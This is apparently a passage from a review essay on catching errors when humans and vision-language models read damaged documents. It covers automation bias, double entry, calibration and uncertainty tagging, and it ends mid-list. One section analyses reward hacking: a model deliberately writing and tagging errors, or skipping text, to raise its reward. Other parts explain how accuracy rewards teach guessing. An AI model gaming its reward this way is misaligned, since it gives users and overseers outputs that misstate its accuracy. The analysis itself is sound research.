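Even when people type the data themselves, comparing it with the original by eye is a weak check. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to enter 30 data sheets by typing them once, typing them once and checking them visually, or typing them twice so that a program could flag the differences. The visual checkers left about 31 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who did no checking. Another randomised study, *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify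 More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011), found that visual checking left 14 times as many errors as double entry.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested people on supposed AI readings. They showed 2,784 participants tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table stood a value, "according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact written the values themselves and planted errors of several kinds:

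| Planted error | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong characters, such as one digit for another | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A number that broke the task's rules for which values count | 31% |

Participants therefore accepted nearly one in five of the wrong digits, even though the correct number was on the same screen. Four of the seven readings that counted towards the result were wrong. Errors are much rarer in most offices, so reviewers there have less reason to stay alert and may miss a larger share.

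Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a reading. They accepted more wrong readings than the others, presumably to avoid the extra work, but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. People who distrusted AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but also changed more correct values.

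Live correction of speech transcripts produced a similar result. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups of people edited a machine's transcript as it appeared and lowered the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%. Two thirds of the errors remained, although people correcting a live transcript have far less time than people checking scanned forms.

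A study of Bangladeshi land records points the other way. Munim and colleagues had four operators type half of their pages from the scan and check a VLM's drafts of the other half. Accuracy did not fall when they worked from drafts. But this is weak evidence that operators notice confident mistakes, because the study used only 30 pages of each kind and the drafts had few errors to miss. Sixteen index pages went to the quick check. At the error rate the researchers measured on a larger set (19 pages in 2,702), the chance that any of them contained an error was only about 11%.

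A better experiment would plant plausible errors in VLM drafts, give the drafts to one group, and have another group type the same pages from the image alone. Beck and colleagues planted errors but had no group that worked without suggestions, while Munim and colleagues had such a group but didn't plant errors. An office could test its own staff in a similar way by adding a few known errors to the day's drafts, much as reCAPTCHA added control words. This would give it a figure for accepted machine errors, which Lonkar wants recorded.

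People can also do the reading first and have a model check it. For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), human reviewers extracted results from research papers, and GPT-4 then checked them against the source. A person decided the cases where the model disagreed. The model's suggestions could not influence the initial extraction, but the reviewers had to do all of it themselves.

*FlowExtract* (2026), a paper on maintenance flowcharts, draws a different lesson from earlier research on automation bias. It recommends that software leave doubtful items out and let an expert fill the gaps, because reviewers notice missing information more easily than wrong information. This is a reason for software to refuse to guess even when a person will check everything. The approach only works if the software marks the gaps.

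### Typing everything twice

In double entry, two people type the same document without seeing each other's work, a program compares the results, and somebody settles the differences from the original. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, compared it with single entry and with a scanner on questionnaires from 200 Danish hip patients. The scanner stopped and called an operator whenever it could not interpret an answer. These are the errors that remained:

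| | Typed once | Typed twice | Scanner with operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,608 check-box fields | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 handwritten numbers | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With check boxes, the scanner matched double entry and sent the operator at most about 2% of the items on any questionnaire. With handwritten numbers, it sent the operator 20 of the 99, and three still ended up wrong. Paulsen and colleagues acknowledge that three errors are too few to rank the methods. Results also don't carry over easily from one form to another. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a review of many such studies, found between 2 and 358 errors per 10,000 fields for optical scanning.

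Double entry costs far more than machine reading. Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The American Medical Directory Panel*, paid €14.70 a page to have a register of American doctors from 1912 and 1921 typed twice. Running commercial OCR and a VLM on the same register cost about €0.03 a page, not counting the time researchers spent building and reviewing the system.

### Misreadings that reach nobody

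If an office sends people only the readings that score below 95%, a wrong reading that scores 99% enters the database unchecked. Hiring more keyers would not help, because they never see the image. Lowering the confidence of every reading would not help either if the wrong one still scored higher than most of the right ones.

The Postal Service's figure of 99% is the share of addresses that the machines can read, which may differ from the share they read correctly. When the Postal Service upgraded its readers, it set separate targets for the two: raising the read rate by eight percentage points and cutting the error rate by up to half. A misread address gets a valid barcode for the wrong place, and the next person who could notice the mistake is the mail carrier.

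A second OCR program can expose some of these errors. In the reCAPTCHA test, both programs misread 7.3% of the words, about 1,760. Most of these were still flagged and sent to people, because the programs made different mistakes or produced strings that were not in the dictionary. Of the words that were not flagged, 99.74% were right. The system typically flagged about a quarter of a text. If it did so here, roughly 47 wrong words were not flagged, which is less than 3% of those that both programs misread but more than a fifth of reCAPTCHA's 216 errors. Some of the other errors arose because both programs overlooked a word, which left nothing to compare.

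That success depended on mistakes that were easy to detect. When VLMs misread a word, they tend to return a plausible one, which passes a dictionary check. Their readings of the damaged Uruguayan page differed, but related models can make the same mistake, and comparing their readings would not reveal it.

The second reader should therefore share as little as possible with the first. In *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, health workers typed every questionnaire and a separate team scanned it. In the first comparison, 2.67% of answers differed, and staff settled them from the paper forms. Dahl and colleagues combined two machine methods, a set of parsing rules and a VLM. For 1921, the rules recovered 97.4% of the records in the typed transcription, the VLM 94.1%, and the two together 98.3%. For 1912, combining them added less than half a percentage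 point to the result from the rules alone. Both methods took the doctors' names from the same OCR text, so if the OCR program misread a name, both could give the same wrong name. Dahl and colleagues stress that they measured agreement with the typists, whose own error rate is unknown.

Format checks test a reading against what the field can contain. In the 2000 census, according to documentation from Social Explorer, the system showed a number to a keyer if its score was too low or if the value fell outside an expected range. The range check could catch a confident misreading that the score would have let through, such as an age of 190, but not an age of 60 misread as 80. WJEC's *How input data is checked for errors*, a teaching guide from a Welsh exam board, illustrates the same limit with a postcode that has the correct format but belongs to another address.

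A check digit is a stricter test. In the simplest version, the issuer ends each number with a digit that makes the sum of all the digits a multiple of 10. The number 4163 gets a 6, because 4 + 1 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 20. If a reader returns 41836 instead of 41636, the sum is 22 and the program rejects it. A single wrong digit always fails, because it changes the sum by 1 to 9. Two wrong digits pass if their changes cancel out, which happens about one time in nine if the errors are random, and a wholly invented number passes one time in ten. Swedish organisation numbers contain a more elaborate check digit, so a short program could have rejected many of the near misses that GPT-4o made on receipts. But someone has to add the digit before the document is printed, and doctors don't add check digits to doses.

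Random audits can be used on any document. The office picks some accepted readings at random, whatever their scores, and has people read them again. The Census Bureau monitored a sample of images and data this way for the 2000 census to check whether its contractors had captured the answers accurately. An audit lets the office estimate how many errors are getting through, but it corrects few of them. Of the 2,702 land-record pages that went to the quick check, 19 had errors. An audit of one page in ten would have found about two of those 19, and an audit of 100 pages would have found none about half the time.

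Auditors should type what they read in the image without seeing the machine's reading. If they saw it and accepted wrong digits as often as the participants in the emissions experiment did, an audit would miss nearly a fifth of the errors. Blind typing is affordable on a small sample. At the price Dahl and colleagues paid, double entry of 1% of the pages would add about €0.15 to the average cost of a page.

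An office can also choose what to check based on how much harm an error would do. The Roseville police, for example, check every alert, regardless of the camera software's confidence. A pharmacy could have someone type every dose a second time from the image.

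## Training models to mark what they cannot read

A reviewer can find a misreading faster if the model has already marked the word as doubtful, but VLMs seldom do this. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, attribute this to the later stages of training, which emphasise accuracy and so encourage a model to guess when it is unsure. They and a team at ByteDance each changed what their model was rewarded for during training. One model learned to leave gaps for characters it couldn't see, and the other learned to put tags around its guesses.

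### Why accuracy rewards teach guessing

Suppose a model is learning to read the prescription with the smudged digit, and 5, 6, 8 and 9 are equally likely. It gets one point for the right dose and zero for anything else, including a refusal. A guess scores 0.25 points on average, so the model does best by always guessing. Guessing would still be best with only a 1% chance of being right, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal.

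If each wrong answer costs a point, the same guess earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points on average, and refusing becomes the better choice. More generally, if a wrong answer costs c points and a refusal earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right pays only when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence. A penalty of 199 points would reproduce the 99.5% threshold from the cheque example.

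Partial credit for nearly correct text still rewards guessing. Suppose the score is 1 minus the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer string. If the true text is "60 mg" and the first digit is illegible, a wrong digit and a missing digit both score 0.8. A guess that is right a quarter of the time averages 0.85, which is better than leaving the digit out. Writing "[illegible]" in place of the digit scores only 0.27, because the mark counts as 11 edits.

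### Group relative policy optimisation

Both teams used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Their method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which according to *DocThinker* (2025) first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the answers differ.
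2. A program scores each answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version.

Older methods train a second network to estimate how good an answer is. GRPO does not need one because it compares each answer with the others in its group.

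Here are four invented answers to the smudged prescription, where the true dose is 60 mg, under two scoring rules:

| Answer | Score if errors cost nothing | Advantage | Score if errors cost 1 point | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
| 80 mg | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| 50 mg | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| First digit marked illegible | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |

Training under the first rule discourages the refusal as strongly as it discourages the wrong doses. The second rule encourages the refusal, though it encourages the lucky guess more. On other images with the same smudge, the true digit is 5, 8 or 9, so a habit of writing "60" loses more than it gains over many images.

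If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that image. GRPO therefore can't teach a model to write a mark that never appears in its sampled answers, and both teams first trained their models on examples that contained marks.

Hawkeye, the reader for blurred text, shows what GRPO does with no reward for admitting doubt. Tang and Shin sampled eight transcriptions of each video frame and scored them by word overlap with the true text:

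F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the output + words in the true text)

A wrong word lengthens the output and lowers the F1 score, so the model can't raise its score by writing every word it can think of. But adding a word raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Hawkeye's average F1 was about 0.73, so even a word with a 40% chance of being right would raise the expected score, and the score gives no credit for a warning that the word may be wrong. The smaller version of Hawkeye read 70% of the words correctly, up from 57% before training.

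### Gaps for hidden characters

ByteDance's researchers built a benchmark called KIE-HVQA, which they describe in *Seeing is Believing?*. It has 400 test questions about identity cards, receipts and other documents, such as "What is the value for total carbohydrate?" A program had blurred or covered some characters of each answer. The labels divide the characters into three groups:

- Clear characters, which the model must copy.
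- Partly hidden characters that a person could still recognise. The model must include them in the answer but mark them as damaged.
- Characters that nobody could recognise. The model must leave a gap and not guess.

In one example, a character is missing from the carbohydrate figure on a food label. An earlier Qwen model answered "54.1g", while the ByteDance model wrote "5", a marker for a hidden character, and ".1g". In another, GPT-4o gave a sodium figure as "224mg". The ByteDance model gave the same digits but marked the middle one as partly hidden, so it can either decline to guess a character or guess it and tag the guess.

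Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL, at 7 billion parameters, on artificially damaged words. Each example came with written reasoning about which letters were visible. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that can't see images, wrote this reasoning from descriptions that GPT-4o had produced. GRPO then used a reward with this structure:

reward = (weighted sum of three similarity scores) × (1 − counting errors)

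The similarity scores cover the unclear characters, the clear characters and the final answer, and each is calculated from character edits as in the "60 mg" example. The second factor lowers the reward when the model's output contains the wrong number of clear or unclear characters, so marking everything as hidden reduces the reward.

The main change is to the correct final answer, which now has a space in place of any completely hidden character. If the 6 in "60 mg" is hidden, only leaving a space there scores 1. Writing "80 mg" or even the original "60 mg" scores 0.8 for that part, because both fill a space that should be empty.

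These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, original | 20.0 | 24.2 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| After training on examples | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| After GRPO as well | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

The final version of *Seeing is Believing?*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, puts the margin over GPT-4o at about 28 percentage points, which matches the averages in the table. It calls the measure "hallucination-free accuracy", but the averages come from similarity scores, so they don't measure the share of answers without invented characters.

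The margin also exaggerates how much better the trained model was at admitting doubt. It was 25 points ahead of GPT-4o on unclear characters but 33 points ahead on clear ones, where there was nothing to admit. GPT-4o reads clear print far better than its score of 23 suggests. It more likely scored low because it often failed to sort its answer into the required parts, which the ByteDance model had been trained to do. Lee and colleagues say the benchmark tests whether a model recognises that the visual evidence is gone, but the headline score also depends heavily on following the format. The results list identical numbers for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models in every column, which suggests a copying error and makes the trained model's starting score uncertain.

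Comparing different rewards gives better evidence, because every version had practised the format. On unclear characters, the model scored 44.2 when rewarded only for clear characters, 54.1 when rewarded only for the final answer, and 61.3 with all the rewards. The model trained on examples alone scored 57.3. If the three runs started from that model, rewarding only clear characters undid some of what it had learned about unclear ones.

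The extra training hardly affected how well the model read undamaged text and documents. On three standard question sets, the retrained model scored 180, 179 and 183, compared with 181, 181 and 182 for the original.

General training against hallucination is a poor substitute for practice on damaged characters. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) later compared four versions of a method, including its own, that uses pairs of better and worse answers to teach a model to rely more on the image. All four slightly raised accuracy on a different test for invented text, but they lowered accuracy on KIE-HVQA from 43.5% to between 27.8% and 31.6%. The researchers partly blame the benchmark's long, complicated prompts, which a small model may follow less well after extra training. They also warn that such training can make a model more cautious while damaging its ability to read.

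### Guesses inside tags

Guan and colleagues let the model keep guessing but trained it to put tags around any part of the transcription it rates as unreliable. The fullest description of their training is in Paper Notes' research summary, *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*.

In the first stage, the original Qwen2.5-VL transcribes damaged pages. A program compares each transcription with the true text and puts tags around the model's errors, leaving the wrong words in place. If the model skipped a word, the program tags the nearest one. These automatic marks are called pseudo-labels, and they require no human judgement of what is legible. The model then learns from about 48,000 examples, including some clean pages with correct transcriptions, which keep it from learning to copy its own mistakes.

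According to Paper Notes, this stage was essential because GRPO alone produced almost no useful tags. The model rarely wrote a tag for the reward to reinforce. When the first stage used randomly placed tags, the model learned the format but not where the tags belonged.

The second stage used GRPO on 107,520 damaged images. The reward combines accuracy with the quality of the tags:

reward = (1 − e) + λ × η × e × F

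Here e is the error rate of the transcription, and F measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the tags match the errors. The constant λ is 0.9, and η is normally 1. The model loses e points for its errors and can recover up to 90% of those points by tagging the errors accurately.

F combines precision (the share of tagged words that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong words that have a tag). In the reward, precision counts more than recall. For a page of 1,000 words with 200 errors, the formula gives these results:

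| What the model tags | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0% | 0.80 |
| Every word | 20% | 100% | 0.84 |
| 120 wrong words and 40 correct ones | 75% | 60% | 0.93 |
| Exactly the 200 wrong words | 100% | 100% | 0.98 |

Tagging everything earns a slightly higher reward than tagging nothing, so the reward formula alone does not rule it out. But GRPO compares answers within a group, and once some of them have well-placed tags, both shortcuts score below the group's average. When the researchers weighted recall more heavily than precision, precision collapsed and accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.4%.

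### Errors made on purpose

A model could also exploit the scoring by writing nonsense and tagging it, since errors made on purpose are easy to find. With λ at 1, perfect tags would restore every lost point, so a page of tagged gibberish would score as well as a perfect transcription. When Guan and colleagues tried this setting, the tags looked much better than before, but accuracy fell to 76.7%.

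With λ at 0.9, the highest possible reward is 1 − 0.1e, which falls as errors increase. Paper Notes concludes that an extra error always lowers the reward, even with a perfect tag. This is true of a model whose tags are already perfect, but a model that tags badly can gain by making and tagging extra errors. Suppose a page of 1,000 words has 160 errors, and the model tags 40 of them along with 40 correct words, for a reward of 0.900. If it deliberately misspells another 100 words and tags them all, the reward rises to 0.907, because the better match between tags and errors outweighs the lost accuracy. The finished model does not seem to have exploited this, since its accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.0% for the original Qwen.

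The scoring also treats words missing beside a tag as if they were inside it, so a model could skip a difficult paragraph, put one tag in its place and get credit for the whole gap. To prevent this, η drops to one half when the output and the true text differ too much in length. Without this rule, the model learned to write shorter transcriptions, and accuracy fell to 78.2%.

### Errors that the tags miss

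The researchers tested the model on Blur-OCR, a set of 2,048 images made from Project Gutenberg's free e-books. A program added noise, blur, background textures and covered areas to the images and lowered their resolution. The model's tags had an F1 score of 0.685, with precision and recall weighted equally.

An F1 of 0.685 does not mean that the model caught 68.5% of its errors. Paper Notes gives the recall as 0.620, and the formula for F1 then implies a precision of about 0.77. For 1,000 words read with 83.9% accuracy, this works out roughly as follows:

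| | Tagged | Not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 61 |
| Correct | 31 | 808 |

A reviewer who looked up every tagged word would check about 131 words and could correct 100 errors, as long as a person could read the original page. That would raise accuracy from about 84% to 94%. The other 61 errors would look like ordinary text, and the reviewer might trust them more because the model had left them unmarked. About 7% of the untagged words are wrong, which is fine for searching old novels but far too high for doses or names in an archive.

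The tags are still much better than the alternatives in the same test. Flagging words by Qwen's own probabilities, without retraining it, gave an F1 of 0.410, and comparing the outputs of five models gave 0.491. The large commercial models scored much lower, at 0.039 for GPT-4o, 0.163 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.205 for Claude Opus 4. Gemini would have reached about 0.30 by tagging every word, so its low score probably means it tagged too few.

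According to the conference page, titled *Teaching LLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR*, the model substantially outperforms both open and closed systems. That is true of the tags, but the closed systems had not been trained on this kind of tag or these kinds of damage. Gemini's accuracy was 82.6%, close to the trained model's, so the two differed mainly in how well they tagged uncertain text.

### A gap or a guess for the reviewer

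Suppose a pharmacist is checking the model's reading of the smudged dose against an image of the prescription. If the model leaves a gap before "0 mg", the pharmacist sees that a digit is missing and has to look for it in the image. If the model writes a tagged "80 mg", the pharmacist starts from a suggestion and may accept it too easily, as some people did with wrong digits in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.

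A tag should reduce this effect because it warns the reviewer about a particular character, and the participants in that experiment got no such warning. How often the warning is justified also matters. About three quarters of the words that Guan and colleagues' model tagged were wrong, so a reviewer would keep finding errors and have reason to stay alert.

Tagged guesses keep more information than gaps. Of the roughly 131 tagged words in the example, 31 were correct, and a model that left gaps would have omitted them. Many of the wrong guesses may also be close enough to help a reader or a search engine find the right word. Because a program can turn tagged guesses into gaps later, an office could store the guesses and hide them from the people who check doses.

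Gaps are safer if the output passes through software that removes tags, as FromThePage's plain-text export does. But a gap needs a visible mark. *Seeing is Believing?* uses a space for each unrecognisable character in the final answer, so "60 mg" could become "0 mg" if the first digit is unrecognisable and a program trims the spaces.

Neither format lists the other possible readings. A pharmacist who phones the doctor might find "50, 60, 80 or 90" more useful than a gap or a single guess.

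### Who decides what is illegible

The two projects define doubt differently. The ByteDance team treats it as a property of the image. A program cropped each damaged character, and GPT-4o and a large Qwen2.5-VL model separately labelled it as visible or not. Human experts decided only the cases where the models disagreed, so if both models made the same mistake, the wrong label went into the benchmark. The benchmark also tests both models, so they are scored partly against their own labels.

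A single cropped character is harder to recognise than one in a word. Editors who follow the Leiden Conventions also judge letters out of context, but a business that wants the right invoice total may prefer to let the model use the rest of the page. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) uses scientific figures to test two kinds of blurred label: those that are impossible to recover and those that a capable model could infer, for example by matching the colours in a legend. GPT-4o proposed labels of each kind, and human annotators confirmed or replaced its choices. A model should admit that it doesn't know the first kind and infer the second.

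In Guan and colleagues' approach, a word should be tagged as doubtful only if the model gets it wrong. If the model correctly fills in a hidden word from context, the word should have no tag, however bad the image. This suits a reader who wants to find errors, but a historian can't tell from the result which words the model read from the image and which it guessed. The same page also needs different tags for different models.

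That flexibility helps with writing that is legible only to some readers. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested 14 VLMs on 158 writing systems. On the 148 least common ones, even the best model transcribed fewer than 7.7% of sentences with a CER below 5%, and the models tended to write fluent text in a familiar script instead of abstaining. Labeling by image sharpness would mark those pages as legible, while labeling by the model's errors would tag nearly all of the output.

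### Artificial damage and newer models

Software produced most of the damage in both projects, so the true text can be known, but a model may learn to recognise the blurs and black patches that the program makes. Real damage, such as that on the Uruguayan microfilms, may look different. Many of Project Gutenberg's books are also famous, and a VLM may have been trained on their text. A model that can complete a damaged sentence from memory needs fewer tags than it would on a list of unknown names.

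The commercial models in the comparisons, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also far behind those of late 2026. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* reports that newer and larger models handle ambiguous images better than older ones, but that they tend to follow instructions too strictly and often hallucinate as a result. A model told only to "extract all text" may therefore still guess.

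Scores for reading damaged text are more recent than scores for marking uncertainty about it. In October 2026, Tang and Shin found that GPT-6 Astra had an F1 of about 0.72 for word overlap on their blurred videos and photographs, about the same as the much smaller Hawkeye. In the videos, accuracy began to fall when letters were about 20 pixels high, although most of the models they tested could read clean digital letters of only 5 pixels. They gave each model a single attempt, and note that results improve substantially when a model can zoom in and reason about the image, which takes one to seven minutes per picture.

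Their videos could also provide a more realistic test of how well models mark doubt, since the camera moves away from text that was sharp at the start. Several people could mark which words they can still read in each later frame. A researcher could then let current models leave gaps or tag guesses when reading the same frames, and compare those gaps and tags with the human judgements and the models' actual errors.

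## Estimating from outside when a reading should be withheld

Guan and colleagues and the ByteDance team changed how their models were trained, but most organisations that read documents can't retrain theirs. An archive may lack the labelled pages or the hardware, and a business that pays for a commercial service has no access to the model. They have to use the model as it is and estimate how likely each reading is to be wrong. Depending on their access, they can base that estimate on the probabilities behind the output, the confidence the model reports, the numbers inside the network, or only the text that comes back.

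The hardest errors to detect are fluent, confident and repeatable. If a VLM reads the smudged 60 mg as "80 mg" every time, with a score of 99%, its output looks exactly like a correct reading.

### Calibrating the reader's own score

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts readings into groups by score, finds the gap between the average score and the actual accuracy of each group, and averages the gaps:

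ECE = sum over all groups of (share of readings in the group) × |accuracy − average score|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 readings:

| Readings | Average score | Correct | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 98% | 94% | 4 points | 2.4 |
| 300 | 85% | 75% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 100 | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 0.6 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 6.0 percentage points. *On Calibration of Scene-Text Recognition Models* (Slossberg, Anschel and colleagues, 2020) reports almost the same average, 5.98 points, for eight systems that read words in photographs. The systems were consistently overconfident. One read a coffee sign as "COFEEE" with a confidence score of 95.6%.

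Temperature scaling, which Tarride and colleagues used on handwriting, can lower such confidence scores without retraining. Suppose the raw scores are 9 for "8" and 5 for "6", the only two candidates. The "8" gets a probability of 98%. Dividing both raw scores by a constant T of 2 shrinks the difference from 4 to 2, and the probability falls to 88%, though the reader still returns "8". A developer needs some readings with known answers to choose T.

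Slossberg and colleagues calculated a word's score by multiplying the probabilities of its characters. Even when each character's probability is calibrated, the product is calibrated only if the errors are independent. Suppose 5% of the characters in 1,000 five-letter words are wrong, and every character has a calibrated score of 95%. Each word then scores 77%. But if the 250 wrong characters all fall in the same 100 blurred words, 90% of the words are right, so the word scores are 13 points too low.

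Errors tend to depend on one another in attention decoders, because each predicted character helps determine the next. When Slossberg and colleagues calibrated individual characters, these decoders' word scores became less accurate than with no calibration. CTC readers still improved, but less than when the researchers calibrated whole words. Choosing T to match the share of words read entirely correctly reduced the average ECE from 5.98 to 1.75 points, and the score for "COFEEE" fell to 45.3%.

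The researchers also calibrated a score for whether a reading is within one edit of the right word. In another example, "COFEEE" had a 75% chance of being exactly right and a 98% chance of being within one edit. An archive could use the one-edit score for a search that tolerates small differences, but a pharmacy would need the score for an exact match.

Later work supports the main result. *Context-Aware Selective Label Smoothing for Calibrating Sequence Recognition Model* (2023) also reports that scene-text readers are overconfident, and that temperature scaling brought their scores close to their accuracy. Peng (2023), in *Perception and Semantic Aware Regularization for Sequential Confidence Calibration*, describes overconfidence both in characters that look like the right one and in words related in meaning to the right one. The second kind resembles the case of the smudged "dog", whose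 98% score came from the language prior.

### Scores that rank the errors

A low ECE does not make a score useful for deciding which readings to check. In the example above, 84.3% of readings are correct. A reader that gave every reading a score of 84.3% would have an ECE of zero, but no threshold could separate the correct readings from the wrong ones.

Temperature scaling can't fix this either because, as Tarride and colleagues point out, it leaves the ranking of readings unchanged. A clerk with time to check the 100 lowest-scoring readings would check the same 100 with or without scaling.

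A better measure for this purpose is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Munim and colleagues compared several ways of turning token probabilities into a score for a page of land records. The lowest probability on the page (AUROC 0.946) and the product of all the probabilities (0.949) did about equally well, and the average did slightly worse (0.927). The probability of each field's first token was nearly useless (0.525), because the misread digit was often a later one. ConfBench, a test on other documents, found the first token more informative than the average, so the best rule depends on what the fields contain.

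These are strong results, but most of the errors were single digits confused with similar-looking Bengali digits. A plot number has no usual spelling, so a language prior has little effect on the reading, and the uncertainty stays visible in the probabilities. Reading "prbolem" as "problem" is a different kind of error, which the land records do not test.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Commercial services often hide token probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, did this with GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They asked general questions about photographs, not only about text, and degraded the photographs with noise, blur or compression at five levels of severity.

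On the easier questions, accuracy fell slightly as the images got worse, while stated confidence hardly changed. Confidence was higher than accuracy for every model and every kind of damage. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise to the image, it said there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. The models sometimes refused to answer questions about badly damaged images. GPT-4 Vision refused most often on blurred images and also had the lowest calibration error there, but this pattern did not hold for every kind of damage.

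All three models are several generations old. Their owners did not release token probabilities, so Borszukovszki and colleagues could not check whether these were a better signal than stated confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, made that comparison with small open models, using photographs of food and four possible answers. The stated confidence of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Under severe glare, where the model got 13 of 100 answers wrong, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 and average token probability had 0.91. The similar results on clean images are weak evidence, because the model made only one mistake there.

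In severe low light, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but stated confidence fell by only 3 points and token probability by 6. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model. This check could catch a dark photograph of a prescription, but not a typo that the model corrects when reading a clean page.

Developers can also ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". This avoids relying on a stated confidence score, which the model may have learned to repeat. Asking it to reason first may not help, since *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that written reasoning makes vision-language models overconfident.

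Another approach is to tell the model to abstain when it is unsure. According to *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, this works almost perfectly in several tests on everyday photographs but not on the shapes of galaxies, where the models lack the specialised knowledge to recognise when they are unsure. They may have the same problem with rare scripts and old handwriting.

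### Reading doubt inside the network

If the model runs on the user's own computer, the user can also read the values it computes internally. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) left the VLM unchanged and trained small networks, called probes, to predict from these values whether its answer was right.

The best version uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each layer, the program averages the hidden states over the words of the answer and trains a separate probe on the average. It then keeps the five probes that do best on a validation set and combines their votes. Another version uses the answer's attention to the image.

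The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL, at 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 3, at 12 billion, on four sets of questions about text. One covered many OCR tasks, one covered charts, maps and web pages, one used photographs of signs and documents, and one used videos filmed from a driver's or a household robot's point of view. They counted a decision as right if the system answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer. These are the averages over the four sets:

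| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to answer "I don't know" if unsure | 42.7% | 50.4% |
| Asking the model to rate its answer from 1 to 5 | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Average token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| A VLM trained to judge the answers | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Voting probes on hidden states | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The probes beat token probability by 8.1 and 6.7 points and self-rating by far more. Yao and colleagues report a 7.6% improvement over the best alternatives, but the probes' average lead over the strongest competitor for each model was smaller, at 2.8 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. Qwen got nearly 60% of the questions wrong, so a rule that withheld every answer would have been right that often.

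On three of the four sets, the most useful layers were in the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 20 in Qwen and 20 to 30 in Gemma. This fits Shu and colleagues' finding that intermediate layers sometimes favour the right token before the final layers override it. A probe on those layers might therefore catch some language-prior errors that the output probabilities miss.

The scrambled words suggest the opposite, because those that Qwen3-VL silently corrected had barely changed its internal numbers. Lee and colleagues looked only at the final layer, so an earlier one might still contain a signal. Yao and colleagues covered text with white boxes, added noise, asked about text that wasn't there, and started the model's answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Probes trained on the ordinary photographs made the right decision in 82.5% of these cases on average. The tests show that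 a probe can detect missing evidence and expressed doubt, but they did not include the harder case of clean text with altered spelling, where the model has the evidence and expresses no doubt.

### Reading the same crop five times

A user who sees only the model's text output can ask for the same reading several times. The simplest way is to have the model choose its words partly at random and compare the answers, but this mostly measures the model's own probabilities again. If the model gives "80 mg" a probability of 95%, five random answers will all be "80 mg" about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), whether or not the page gives that dose. *Beyond Logprobs* reports that this kind of self-consistency failed as a way to decide which document fields to send to a person.

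Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, change the image instead. Their program works with any VLM and needs neither its probabilities nor its internal numbers:

1. It makes five versions of a cropped word, consisting of the original and four that it has shifted, cropped or resized slightly.
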